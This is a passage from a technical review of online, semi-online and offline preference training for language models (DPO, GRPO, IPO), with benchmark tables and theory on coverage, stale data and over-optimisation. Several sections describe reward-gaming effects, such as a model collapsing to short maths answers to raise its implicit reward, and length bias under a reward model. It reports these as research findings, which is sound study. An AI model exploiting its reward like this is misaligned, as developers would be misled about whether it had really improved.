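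In experiments from early 2024, they trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models they used, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as annotator. Human raters compared the trained model's outputs with those of a model trained with offline DPO, on three tasks.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
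| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On summarisation, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. The online model wrote longer answers, which judges tend to favour, but it still had the highest ratings when Guo and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

This comparison changed the annotator as well as the source of the answers. The offline runs learned from human preferences that came with the dataset, and the online runs learned from the judgements of a stronger language model. When Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the model in training, as the annotator on the summarisation task, online DPO won only 36% of comparisons with offline DPO, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator. It won 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S as annotator and 82% with PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-XS did better as an annotator on the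 helpfulness task, where it judged the answers of the larger PaLM 2-S and online DPO won 59%.

Some of the apparent benefit of fresh answers may come from access to a better model. Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, attribute almost all the gains from reinforcement learning with AI feedback to the then-common practice of using a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, to write the fine-tuning examples and a stronger one, such as GPT-4, to judge answers. Fine-tuning alone, on examples written by GPT-4, did better than the existing pipelines.

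Using a language model as the judge makes frequent feedback practical. Guo and colleagues found that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 comparisons, far more than one person could supply. A developer can also change the goal by rewriting the judge's instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, although human ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

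The strongest judges are still too expensive to score every answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a way to use them sparingly. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research experiments, and another copy of Haiku scores them. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives the Haiku judge written criticism to improve its scoring. The paper describes training directly on Opus's scores as impractical, but uses it as the upper limit on performance.

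### Mistakes that a fixed dataset doesn't contain

Suppose a model learning to summarise posts starts adding plausible dates that aren't in the original. If no answer in a fixed dataset contains an invented date, the DPO loss gives no direct signal about invented dates, and the model may invent them more often even as its training loss improves. In an online run, some of the sampled summaries contain invented dates. A competent judge gives those summaries lower scores, and the next update makes them less likely.

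How soon this happens depends on how common the mistake is. Guo and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs, or 256 answers. A mistake in 1% of answers has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in such a batch. A mistake in one answer out of 10,000 has less than a 3% chance, so online training is slow to catch rare errors, but it catches them more reliably as they become more common. A fixed dataset becomes less reliable at catching errors as the model moves away from it, because the data has less to do with the model's behaviour.

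The objection that language models cannot delete tokens doesn't apply to this version of the argument, because the correction happens between updates and the model doesn't need to recover halfway through an answer. Swamy and colleagues raise the harder problem that a reward model trained on the same fixed dataset was not trained on invented dates either. Fresh answers therefore help only if the reward model extrapolates better than the language model does.

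An early study by Tajwar and colleagues in 2024 examined which parts of preference training matter, separating on-policy sampling from negative gradients, the part of an update that lowers the probability of bad answers. In the GRPO example, the two wrong products supply the negative gradient, while supervised fine-tuning on the two correct ones would have none. *The Importance of Online Data* reports that Tajwar and colleagues found separate benefits from on-policy sampling and from losses that contrast good answers with bad ones, and that combining them works best. Tajwar and colleagues also argued that online methods have the advantage when the answers a reward model scores highest are unlike those in the preference data. That fits the example of the invented dates, but doesn't explain why a reward model should be reliable so far from its training data.

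### How much of the answer space the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song and colleagues, measures how well a dataset covers the answers a trained model gives. It assumes the dataset was sampled from the reference model, and divides the trained model's probability of giving an answer by the reference model's. If the largest such ratio is $C$, errors that are rare on the dataset can be up to $C$ times as common in the trained model's own output.

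Offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage, which requires $C$ to be reasonably small for every model that training might produce. Online RL needs only local coverage, which requires $C$ to be small for models within a set KL divergence of the reference model. In both cases the shortfall from the best achievable model is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the dataset. The local value of $C$ is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. Global coverage is extremely hard to achieve if a model may prefer any answer, because there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens and the reference model must give some of them a probability below $10^{-470}$.

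Song and colleagues use an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, to show how DPO can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference model gives A and B a probability of 50% each and never gives C, and that people like A and B equally. The ideal model then keeps the same probabilities. Now suppose that DPO sets the implicit reward of both A and B 0.1 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, each keeps only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its original probability. The other 63% goes to C, an answer about which nobody has expressed any preference. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, and that is still zero. But the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the reference model gives C zero probability.

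Real language models give every answer some probability, so their drift would be large but finite. The underlying problem is that DPO restrains the model only on the answers in the dataset. Estimating the KL divergence requires samples from the trained model, which online RL has, so its penalty applies as soon as the model starts to produce C.

In online RL, bounded reward scores limit how far the model can drift from the reference model. If scores lie between −1 and 1, drifting can raise the average reward by at most 2. The objective subtracts $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a model that has drifted by more than 20 does worse on the objective than the reference model. Without the bound, a reward model could give C an unlimited score and lead online RL to the same failure. *The Importance of Online Data* defends the assumption of bounded scores by noting that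 developers routinely clip or normalise them. It also acknowledges that bounded drift doesn't by itself make $C$ small, since a model can stay within the limit and still make a few answers enormously more likely.

If the KL penalty is what matters, adding it to DPO should help even without new preference judgements. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed dataset and uses fresh, unscored answers only to estimate the KL divergence. When Pythia models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO did better than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference model.

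| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still performed worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues concede that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RL. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

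### Why each batch can make the next one more useful

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes during training. It analyses online DPO in rounds, each using one batch of answer pairs from the latest model.

In this analysis, the error after an update shrinks with the size of the batch and grows with $C$, which measures how poorly the sampling model covers the ideal model's answers, based on variation in the answers' features rather than raw probability ratios. In the worst case $C$ can be as large as $e^{2r}$, where $r$ is the distance between the two models' parameters. This bound is about 403 at a distance of 3, about 7 at a distance of 1, and 1 when the models coincide. If the first batch is large enough to bring the model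 somewhat closer to the ideal, the next batch comes from a model with better coverage, so the same number of comparisons reduces the error further. Offline training does not get this improvement because its data keeps the poor coverage of the model that generated it.

To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from a starting distance of up to $R$, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. The online version needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. With $R = 3$ and $C = 403$, and with all constants and minor factors left out, the formulas give these numbers:

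| Target error | Offline comparisons | Online comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 4,000,000 | 90,000 |

Only the relative sizes are meaningful here. The exponential separation that Kim and colleagues describe is in the multiplier on $C$, which is $1/\varepsilon^2$ offline and only a logarithm online. Both methods need about $C$ comparisons before they can learn much, and at high precision both numbers grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Better offline data can also help a great deal. Kim and colleagues prove that if half of each batch comes from a sampling distribution designed in advance, two rounds are enough and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on $C$.

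The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model's log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. It also assumes that every fresh pair gets a label from the true preferences. This is online training in the strict sense, where each round adds new information, so the result doesn't answer the "no new information" argument. If a reward model supplied the labels instead, the language model would converge quickly on the reward model's preferences, even if they were wrong.

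Kim and colleagues used fixed reward models. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general requests, either with three rounds of fresh answers or with three passes over fixed data. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the starting model won 32.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo and the offline version won 41.3%. The online version won 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so it overtook the offline version only once it had refreshed its data. The two scored similarly on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, with the offline version slightly ahead on some. In a summarisation test with Pythia 1.4B, averaged over five runs, the offline model stopped improving or got worse after its first pass over the data, while the online model kept improving.

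### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Those gains are puzzling under the "no new information" argument because they came without any new human preferences. Swamy and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tightly controlled experiment before trying to explain it. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with identical settings offline and online. The offline run learned from the human comparisons. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The language model then wrote 25 answers per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected pair.

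Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO when GPT-4o judged the answers and both methods used the same number of updates. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO on the same data. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fresh outputs, because the best and worst of 25 answers probably differ more than a typical pair in a human dataset.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing a good one. In their maze example, a route is good if it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, and a learner can pick up that rule from a modest number of examples. But to learn the way through the maze directly from comparisons, the learner needs examples that show which direction to take from every square.

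Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, even when the network is large. Fitting a reward model therefore tends to produce a simple rule for judging outputs, and reinforcement learning then searches for the language model that scores best under that rule. In effect, the two stages search only among language models that are optimal for some simple reward. Direct training on the pairs searches among all language models, including many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the two-stage method gives the same result as direct training restricted to the smaller set, though they know of no practical way to impose that restriction without training a reward model.

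This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The pairs contain the same information whichever method is used, but the two-stage method in effect also assumes that the true standard of quality is simple, and that assumption makes up for missing data when it is right.

Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward can be easier to learn than its ideal language model, even though DPO's theory seems to rule this out by matching every reward to exactly one such model. They say that converting a reward into next-token probabilities is much harder than the reverse, because it requires accounting for every way the answer might continue after each token. DPO's loss looks like the loss for a reward model, but DPO fits those probabilities directly, so it has to learn the result of that calculation from the preference pairs.

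Several of their experiments support this account over its rivals:

- Reward models that score a whole answer predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did. They were also better at picking the best of many new answers.
- A reward model much smaller than the language model picked answers about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries really is the simpler task.
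- Adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely changed the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from sheer quantity of samples.
- Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when all the preference data came from the fine-tuned starting model, so the benefit doesn't depend on training the reward model on a wide range of data.

The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which need hardly any planning. A round of online DPO raised the offline model's win rate by about one percentage point at most. They then replaced the usual standard of quality with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of one written by a person. To judge summaries this way, a reward model would need to know the human summary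 for each post, and a model that knew that summary could simply write it out. Online DPO didn't improve the score, but an extra pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

Both results match the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result also has a more mundane explanation. A reward model that isn't given the human summary may measure similarity to it poorly, in which case no method would gain much from its scores. With unlimited preference data, the advantage should vanish because the pairs alone would determine the best model, but this further prediction remains untested. When Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead throughout. They infer that closing the gap in summarisation would take far more data than they had.

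Fresh sampling is also less fundamental in their account than in coverage theory. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the ideal language model without sampling from the current one, and online RL is just the practical way to find it. Tang and colleagues concluded instead that on-policy data is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as multi-turn conversations or work by AI agents, where producing a good sequence of actions is much harder than recognising one.

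## The case for refreshing the data at intervals

The arguments for fresh outputs don't require every answer to come from the latest version of the model. After ten small updates, a model still makes mostly the same mistakes, so answers it wrote before those updates should still show what needs correcting. Supporters of semi-online training conclude that the data must be recent but need not be regenerated for every update.

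### The synchronisation interval

The synchronisation interval $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the answers. It ranges from 1 for online training to infinity for offline training. The copy is identical to the model under training just after a refresh, then falls one step further behind with each update until it is $s-1$ updates old, so its average age is $(s-1)/2$. A run of 1,000 updates with $s = 100$ uses ten copies, which are about 50 updates old on average.

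Iterative DPO is towards the offline end of this scale. The developer trains on a whole dataset, uses the resulting model to write new answers, has them ranked and starts again. The interval is one pass over the data, or about 940 updates for 60,000 prompts in batches of 64. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which a preference model fitted to the original pairs picks the best and worst of several new answers, and DPO trains on those two. Iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO in that paper's tests, though the repeated generation and labelling make it expensive. The three rounds in Kim and colleagues' experiment are another example of iterative DPO. Semi-online training usually refreshes the data much more often than once per pass.

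### How often DPO needs new answers

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests and mathematics. For the open-ended requests, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored answers with a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B. For mathematics, they used problems from the NuminaMath dataset and checked the final answers automatically. In the DPO runs, the model learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each WildChat prompt, or from one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem.

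The offline runs also used Llama's answers, scored in the same way, but the starting model wrote all of them. This makes the comparison cleaner than Guo and colleagues' test of online DPO, in which both the annotator and the source of the answers changed.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
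| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | not run | not run | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The maths columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the AlpacaEval columns give length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark of user requests. The GPT-4 judge is GPT-4-1106.

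On mathematics, refreshing the data every 100 updates was enough to get the full advantage of online over offline training. The differences among the refreshed runs were about the size of the standard errors. On AlpacaEval, the $s = 10$ model came within two points of online DPO under both judges. On Arena-Hard, it was more than seven points behind online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, well outside the confidence intervals, but within a point of it with GPT-4 as the judge.

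In the maths comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues also replaced the reference model each time they refreshed the DPO data, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference. Some of the offline run's shortfall may therefore come from being held closer to the starting model. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because offline DPO trailed by even more on WildChat, where all the runs kept a fixed reference model.

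The maximum workable $s$ also depends on the size of the dataset. With 1,000 WildChat prompts and 32 prompts per update, a full pass takes about 31 updates. At an interval of 100, the model would train on the prompts more than three times before the answers improved, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that setting too unstable.

The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter starting model, and AI judges made all the open-ended comparisons. The standard errors for mathematics measure variation across repeated samples from a trained model, not across repeated training runs. Despite these limits, *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) cites the result as its reason for using semi-online DPO to design proteins.

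### Entropy, length and sudden failures

Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is zero when the model is certain. On mathematics, entropy fell sharply in the online and semi-online runs, with both DPO and GRPO. The offline run showed no such fall, but the measurement could not have detected one because it used answers from the unchanged starting model. On WildChat the fall was smaller, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores, whereas the maths checker only marks answers right or wrong.

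Adding an entropy bonus to the maths objective, tested at several strengths, did not reliably keep entropy steady. Refreshing the data less often probably doesn't help either, because *BAPO* (2025) found that under GRPO, entropy falls faster as the data gets older.

Answer length changed in opposite directions on the two tasks. On WildChat, answers grew longer because the reward model scores longer answers higher, and Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by choosing checkpoints on a length-adjusted score. On mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference model was prone to collapse into very short answers, and accuracy fell when this happened. Short solutions were more often correct at the start of training, so a model could raise its implicit reward by writing shorter answers instead of improving at mathematics. Updating the reference model reduced this risk.

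DPO runs also often diverged without warning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser, made divergence rarer but slowed learning, which a higher learning rate can offset. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even tiny, noisy gradients can produce full-sized steps. Adding epsilon to the divisor damps those steps. They set epsilon to $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for WildChat.

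Fresh answers did not protect skills that the scorer ignored. Online DPO on WildChat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate only from 32.0 to 36.2, as judged by GPT-4o. Mixing both tasks in every batch gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, close to the specialised run on the first and slightly better on the second. Training on the tasks in sequence made the order important:

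| Order of training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then WildChat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

### A thousand updates on one set of answers

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s = 1$. GRPO is based on the assumption that the model being updated generated the answers, and its correction for older answers lacks the proof that supports PPO's correction. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how far training can depart from this assumption in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*.

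Common GRPO implementations already make about four updates on each set of answers, so Tian and colleagues treat $s = 4$ as standard. They compared it with $s = 1{,}024$, training for 4,096 updates in each case. The standard run refreshed its data 1,024 times and the long-interval run four times. At the start of each of those four stages, the current model wrote about 262,000 answers to maths problems, eight per prompt, and then trained on them without generating more until the next stage.

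Ordinary GRPO does badly on data this old. Like PPO, it clips each token's probability ratio, here to between 0.8 and 1.2. As the model changes, more tokens fall outside that range and contribute nothing to the update. Accuracy then levels off at a lower value.

With a wider range, with limits of 0 and 5, training went well at first and then collapsed because of answers with below-average scores. When the lower limit is 0, training never stops pushing down the probability of a token in such an answer, and over hundreds of updates the model can make that token thousands of times less likely.

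Tian and colleagues then removed different parts of these answers from training to find which ones caused the collapse. Removing only the tokens whose ratio had fallen below $10^{-4}$ didn't help, but removing the tokens that came after them did.

Suppose a low-scoring solution begins with a step to which the model once gave a probability of 10% and now gives 0.0005%. The current model would almost never take that step, so training it on what follows has little value. But the probability of each later token, given that step, may have hardly changed. The ratio of that token's current probability to its old one is then close to 1, and GRPO updates it at full strength. The calculation doesn't account for the model reaching that point 20,000 times less often than before. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) offers some support for this diagnosis. Its correction,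 which accounts for the preceding tokens, kept 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models stable on old data where GRPO did poorly.

Tian and colleagues' method, $\mu$-GRPO, keeps the wider range and drops any below-average answer in which some token's ratio has fallen below $10^{-4}$. This removes between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. Removing the upper limit lowered average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0% to 43.6%.

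Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks was as follows.

| Model | GRPO, $s = 4$ | GRPO, $s = 1{,}024$ | $\mu$-GRPO, $s = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

$\mu$-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy lost by training on old data, and took less training time than standard GRPO. The evidence that it is better than training on fresh data is weak. Three of its four wins are by less than a point, and it clearly lost on Qwen3-Base-8B. For every method, Tian and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which adds noise to small differences. With the new update rule at $s = 4$, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 47.7% accuracy, so some of the gain over standard GRPO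 comes from the rule, not from how often the data is refreshed. In a coding test, fresh-data GRPO scored 39.3% and $\mu$-GRPO 38.6%.

Varying the number of refreshes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the total number of updates held constant, shows how little freshness this kind of task needs.

| Stages | Updates per stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 46.1 |
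| 1 | 4,096 | 45.7 |

The single-stage run is effectively offline training, since the starting model wrote every answer. It finished only 1.6 points behind standard GRPO. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also reports that a simple method using older data matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and coding, with fewer samples.

Supporters of semi-online training therefore agree with the online side that the best results need more than answers from the starting model, and with the offline side that most updates can run on stored data with an offline loss such as DPO's. The "no new information" argument still applies to the WildChat runs, which used a fixed reward model, but not to the maths runs.

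### How far the model drifts between refreshes

An interval of 100 updates is effectively longer when each update is larger. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured this trade-off by varying both $s$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO with no special correction for old data. The table shows when the reward collapsed. The results were identical for both models.

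| Learning rate | $s = 8$ | $s = 16$ | $s = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 updates | 32 updates | 32 updates |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 updates | 64 updates | 64 updates |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 updates | 160 updates |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 updates |

Runs were stable when the interval $s$ multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when the product was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halves the largest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled that time.

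A run can appear stable for hundreds of updates before it collapses. With $s = 32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, training improved at first but failed at 320 updates. At a slightly lower rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$, it was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Song, Xu and colleagues ran most settings only once, though three repeats of the $s = 32$ runs on the larger model collapsed at the same recorded times.

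The rule of thumb seems sound, but the threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Lanchantin and colleagues' maths run at $s = 100$ used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about 30 times over the limit, and trained well. They used DPO, and their large Adam epsilon made the actual steps smaller than the learning rate suggests. Tian and colleagues' plain GRPO run at $s = 1{,}024$ is harder to reconcile with the threshold, because it used the same learning rate and levelled off without collapsing.

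Small software details may explain some of these disagreements. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, refreshing the answers every 96 updates. In three runs, GRPO peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy and then fell to 10% to 28%. The cause was an option in verl, a widely used training library, that computes the ratio from probabilities recalculated by the learner instead of those recorded when the sampler generated the answers. With one update per batch, the ratio is then always exactly 1, so clipping never takes effect, however old the data is.

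When Pan weighted each token by its true ratio, capped at 2, the runs finished at 76% to 79%. At an interval of 64, even the uncorrected runs did not deteriorate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reported similar results with a 1-billion-parameter model that made 32 updates on each batch. Two methods with clipped ratios matched fresh-data training, while methods that ignored the age of the data, or corrected for it without clipping, scored 3.5 to 6.3 points lower.

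Some correction is clearly necessary, but researchers disagree about its form. Tian and colleagues loosen the clipping range for old data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes tightening it for the oldest tokens, arguing that a fixed range becomes brittle as data ages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, is more cautious than either. It accepts a few updates per batch but warns that reusing answers from a much older model can spoil training without any sign in the loss.

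### Tasks with many steps

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that semi-online training would suit AI agents, because the model could keep learning while long attempts at a task finish, but their experiments used only single answers of at most 2,048 tokens. An agent might make dozens of tool calls in one attempt, and some attempts take far longer than others, so developers often run generation and training at the same time to avoid waiting for the slowest. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons why the data then becomes outdated. The copy of the model that writes the answers may be refreshed only occasionally, and even a copy refreshed after every update falls behind while its answers are being generated and queued.

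Long attempts also worsen the problem that Tian and colleagues diagnosed. If the current model is 10% less likely than the old one to take each step of a 50-step attempt, it is about 200 times less likely to complete the whole sequence. The final steps then train it on situations it would rarely reach.

Results from 2026 mostly support this, although corrections help a great deal. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) found that running generation and training in parallel lowered the average score across seven test sets by 5.33 points for Search-R1, a task in which the model uses a search tool. The paper's own correction recovered all but 0.46 of those points. But corrections that work in one setting can fail in another. On GSM8K problems with tool use, two rival methods became unstable partway through and finished at 65% and 71%, while the paper's correction reached 96%. In *COPC* (2026),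 most existing methods for parallel training collapsed late in a search task, but the proposed method stayed stable and kept its advantage with data 64 updates old.

*T²PO* (2026) is an exception. It trained agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and found that training stayed largely stable across several settings that varied the age of the data. It tested only one environment and a limited range of settings, so it is weak evidence about longer tasks.

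Developers who train agents this way limit the age of the training data. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), its training system excludes tokens older than a set maximum at the time of the update but keeps the rest of the attempt, because discarding a long attempt would waste the computation used to generate it.

In multi-turn conversations, the prompts can go out of date as well as the answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers train only the final reply to a stored conversation. If an older model wrote the earlier replies, the new model trains on conversations it would not have produced itself. The developers found it important to use conversations from recent versions of the model. When they did this and released new versions frequently, their semi-online training still improved user engagement.

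## How a fixed preference dataset is over-optimised

When the preference dataset is fixed, the training loss can keep falling while the model's answers get worse. Over-optimisation usually means exploiting the errors of a reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also be wrong. That reward comes from the same network that generates the answers, so if it is too high for some unfamiliar kind of answer, the model already gives that kind of answer too often.

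### Quality rises and then falls

To study over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 ranked pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss falls to zero once the preferred answer's implicit reward exceeds the other's by 1. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of $\beta$, where a smaller value lets the model drift further from the reference model. Each run passed through the data once. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

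With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell, following much the same curve that earlier researchers had fitted to training against a reward model. Under loose regularisation, most runs did best after about a quarter of the data (roughly 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates). The runs had not repeated any pair by then, so repetition can't explain the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones at the same settings and got worse almost immediately. IPO generally drifted less than DPO or SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between two runs mean little, and the evidence is the pattern across 63 combinations of loss, model size and $\beta$.

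The same trend appeared when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Later work found similar declines. Agarwal and colleagues' (2025) DPO runs collapsed, and Kim and colleagues' (2026) offline model stalled or got worse after its first pass. But those experiments used models with only 770 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Since larger models were less prone to the problem in 2024 experiments, the 25% figure is a poor guide to when a current model would peak.

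A developer watching the usual training statistics might not notice the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking pairs and writing answers. Both statistics are calculated on answers in the dataset, while the win rate depends on answers the model writes itself.

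### What the pairs leave undecided

The loss on a ranked pair depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it stays the same if training lowers the log-probability of both answers equally. The probability removed from them goes to other answers, and the pair contains no information about which ones.

To put this formally, Rafailov and colleagues list every possible prompt and answer in one long vector and write each comparison as a row with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Stacking the rows gives a matrix $Q$, and the loss depends only on

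$$Q\,\big(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Any change to the log-probabilities that $Q$ maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged. Because $Q$ has 92,000 rows and roughly $10^{470}$ columns, there are a huge number of such changes. Some of them move probability from answers in the data to answers that nobody has judged.

Their smallest example has one prompt, three possible answers and two contradictory judgements. One person preferred answer 1 to answer 2, and another preferred answer 2. If the reference model gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability, whatever that probability is. With such a reference model and $\beta = 1$, the average loss per pair for four possible models is as follows.

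| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.752 |

The paper's extreme case is (0, 0, 1), which the third row approaches as the first two probabilities shrink together. A model that nearly always gives the unjudged answer fits the data perfectly, and it scores better than the model in the last row, which mostly gives answers that somebody liked. DPO went wrong in Song and colleagues' three-answer example because the implicit reward had an error, but here the loss is at its exact minimum, so neither more training nor a better optimiser would help.

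Contradictory labels simplify the example by giving DPO a finite minimum, but the data would leave the two answers' combined probability undetermined even without them. IPO has a finite target even for a single pair, but it also fixes only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

The argument proves that bad solutions exist, but training might never reach them. Training starts from the reference model, and the model uses the same parameters for every answer, so what it learns about one answer affects the others. Rafailov and colleagues therefore tested a toy version of text generation, in which a small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They fine-tuned the network on three of the 27 possible paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three.

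When trained on a single preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The preferred path often became less likely too. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss does not have a single solution. One preference is far less data than would be used in practice, but the researchers argue that real datasets are also tiny compared with the models trained on them.

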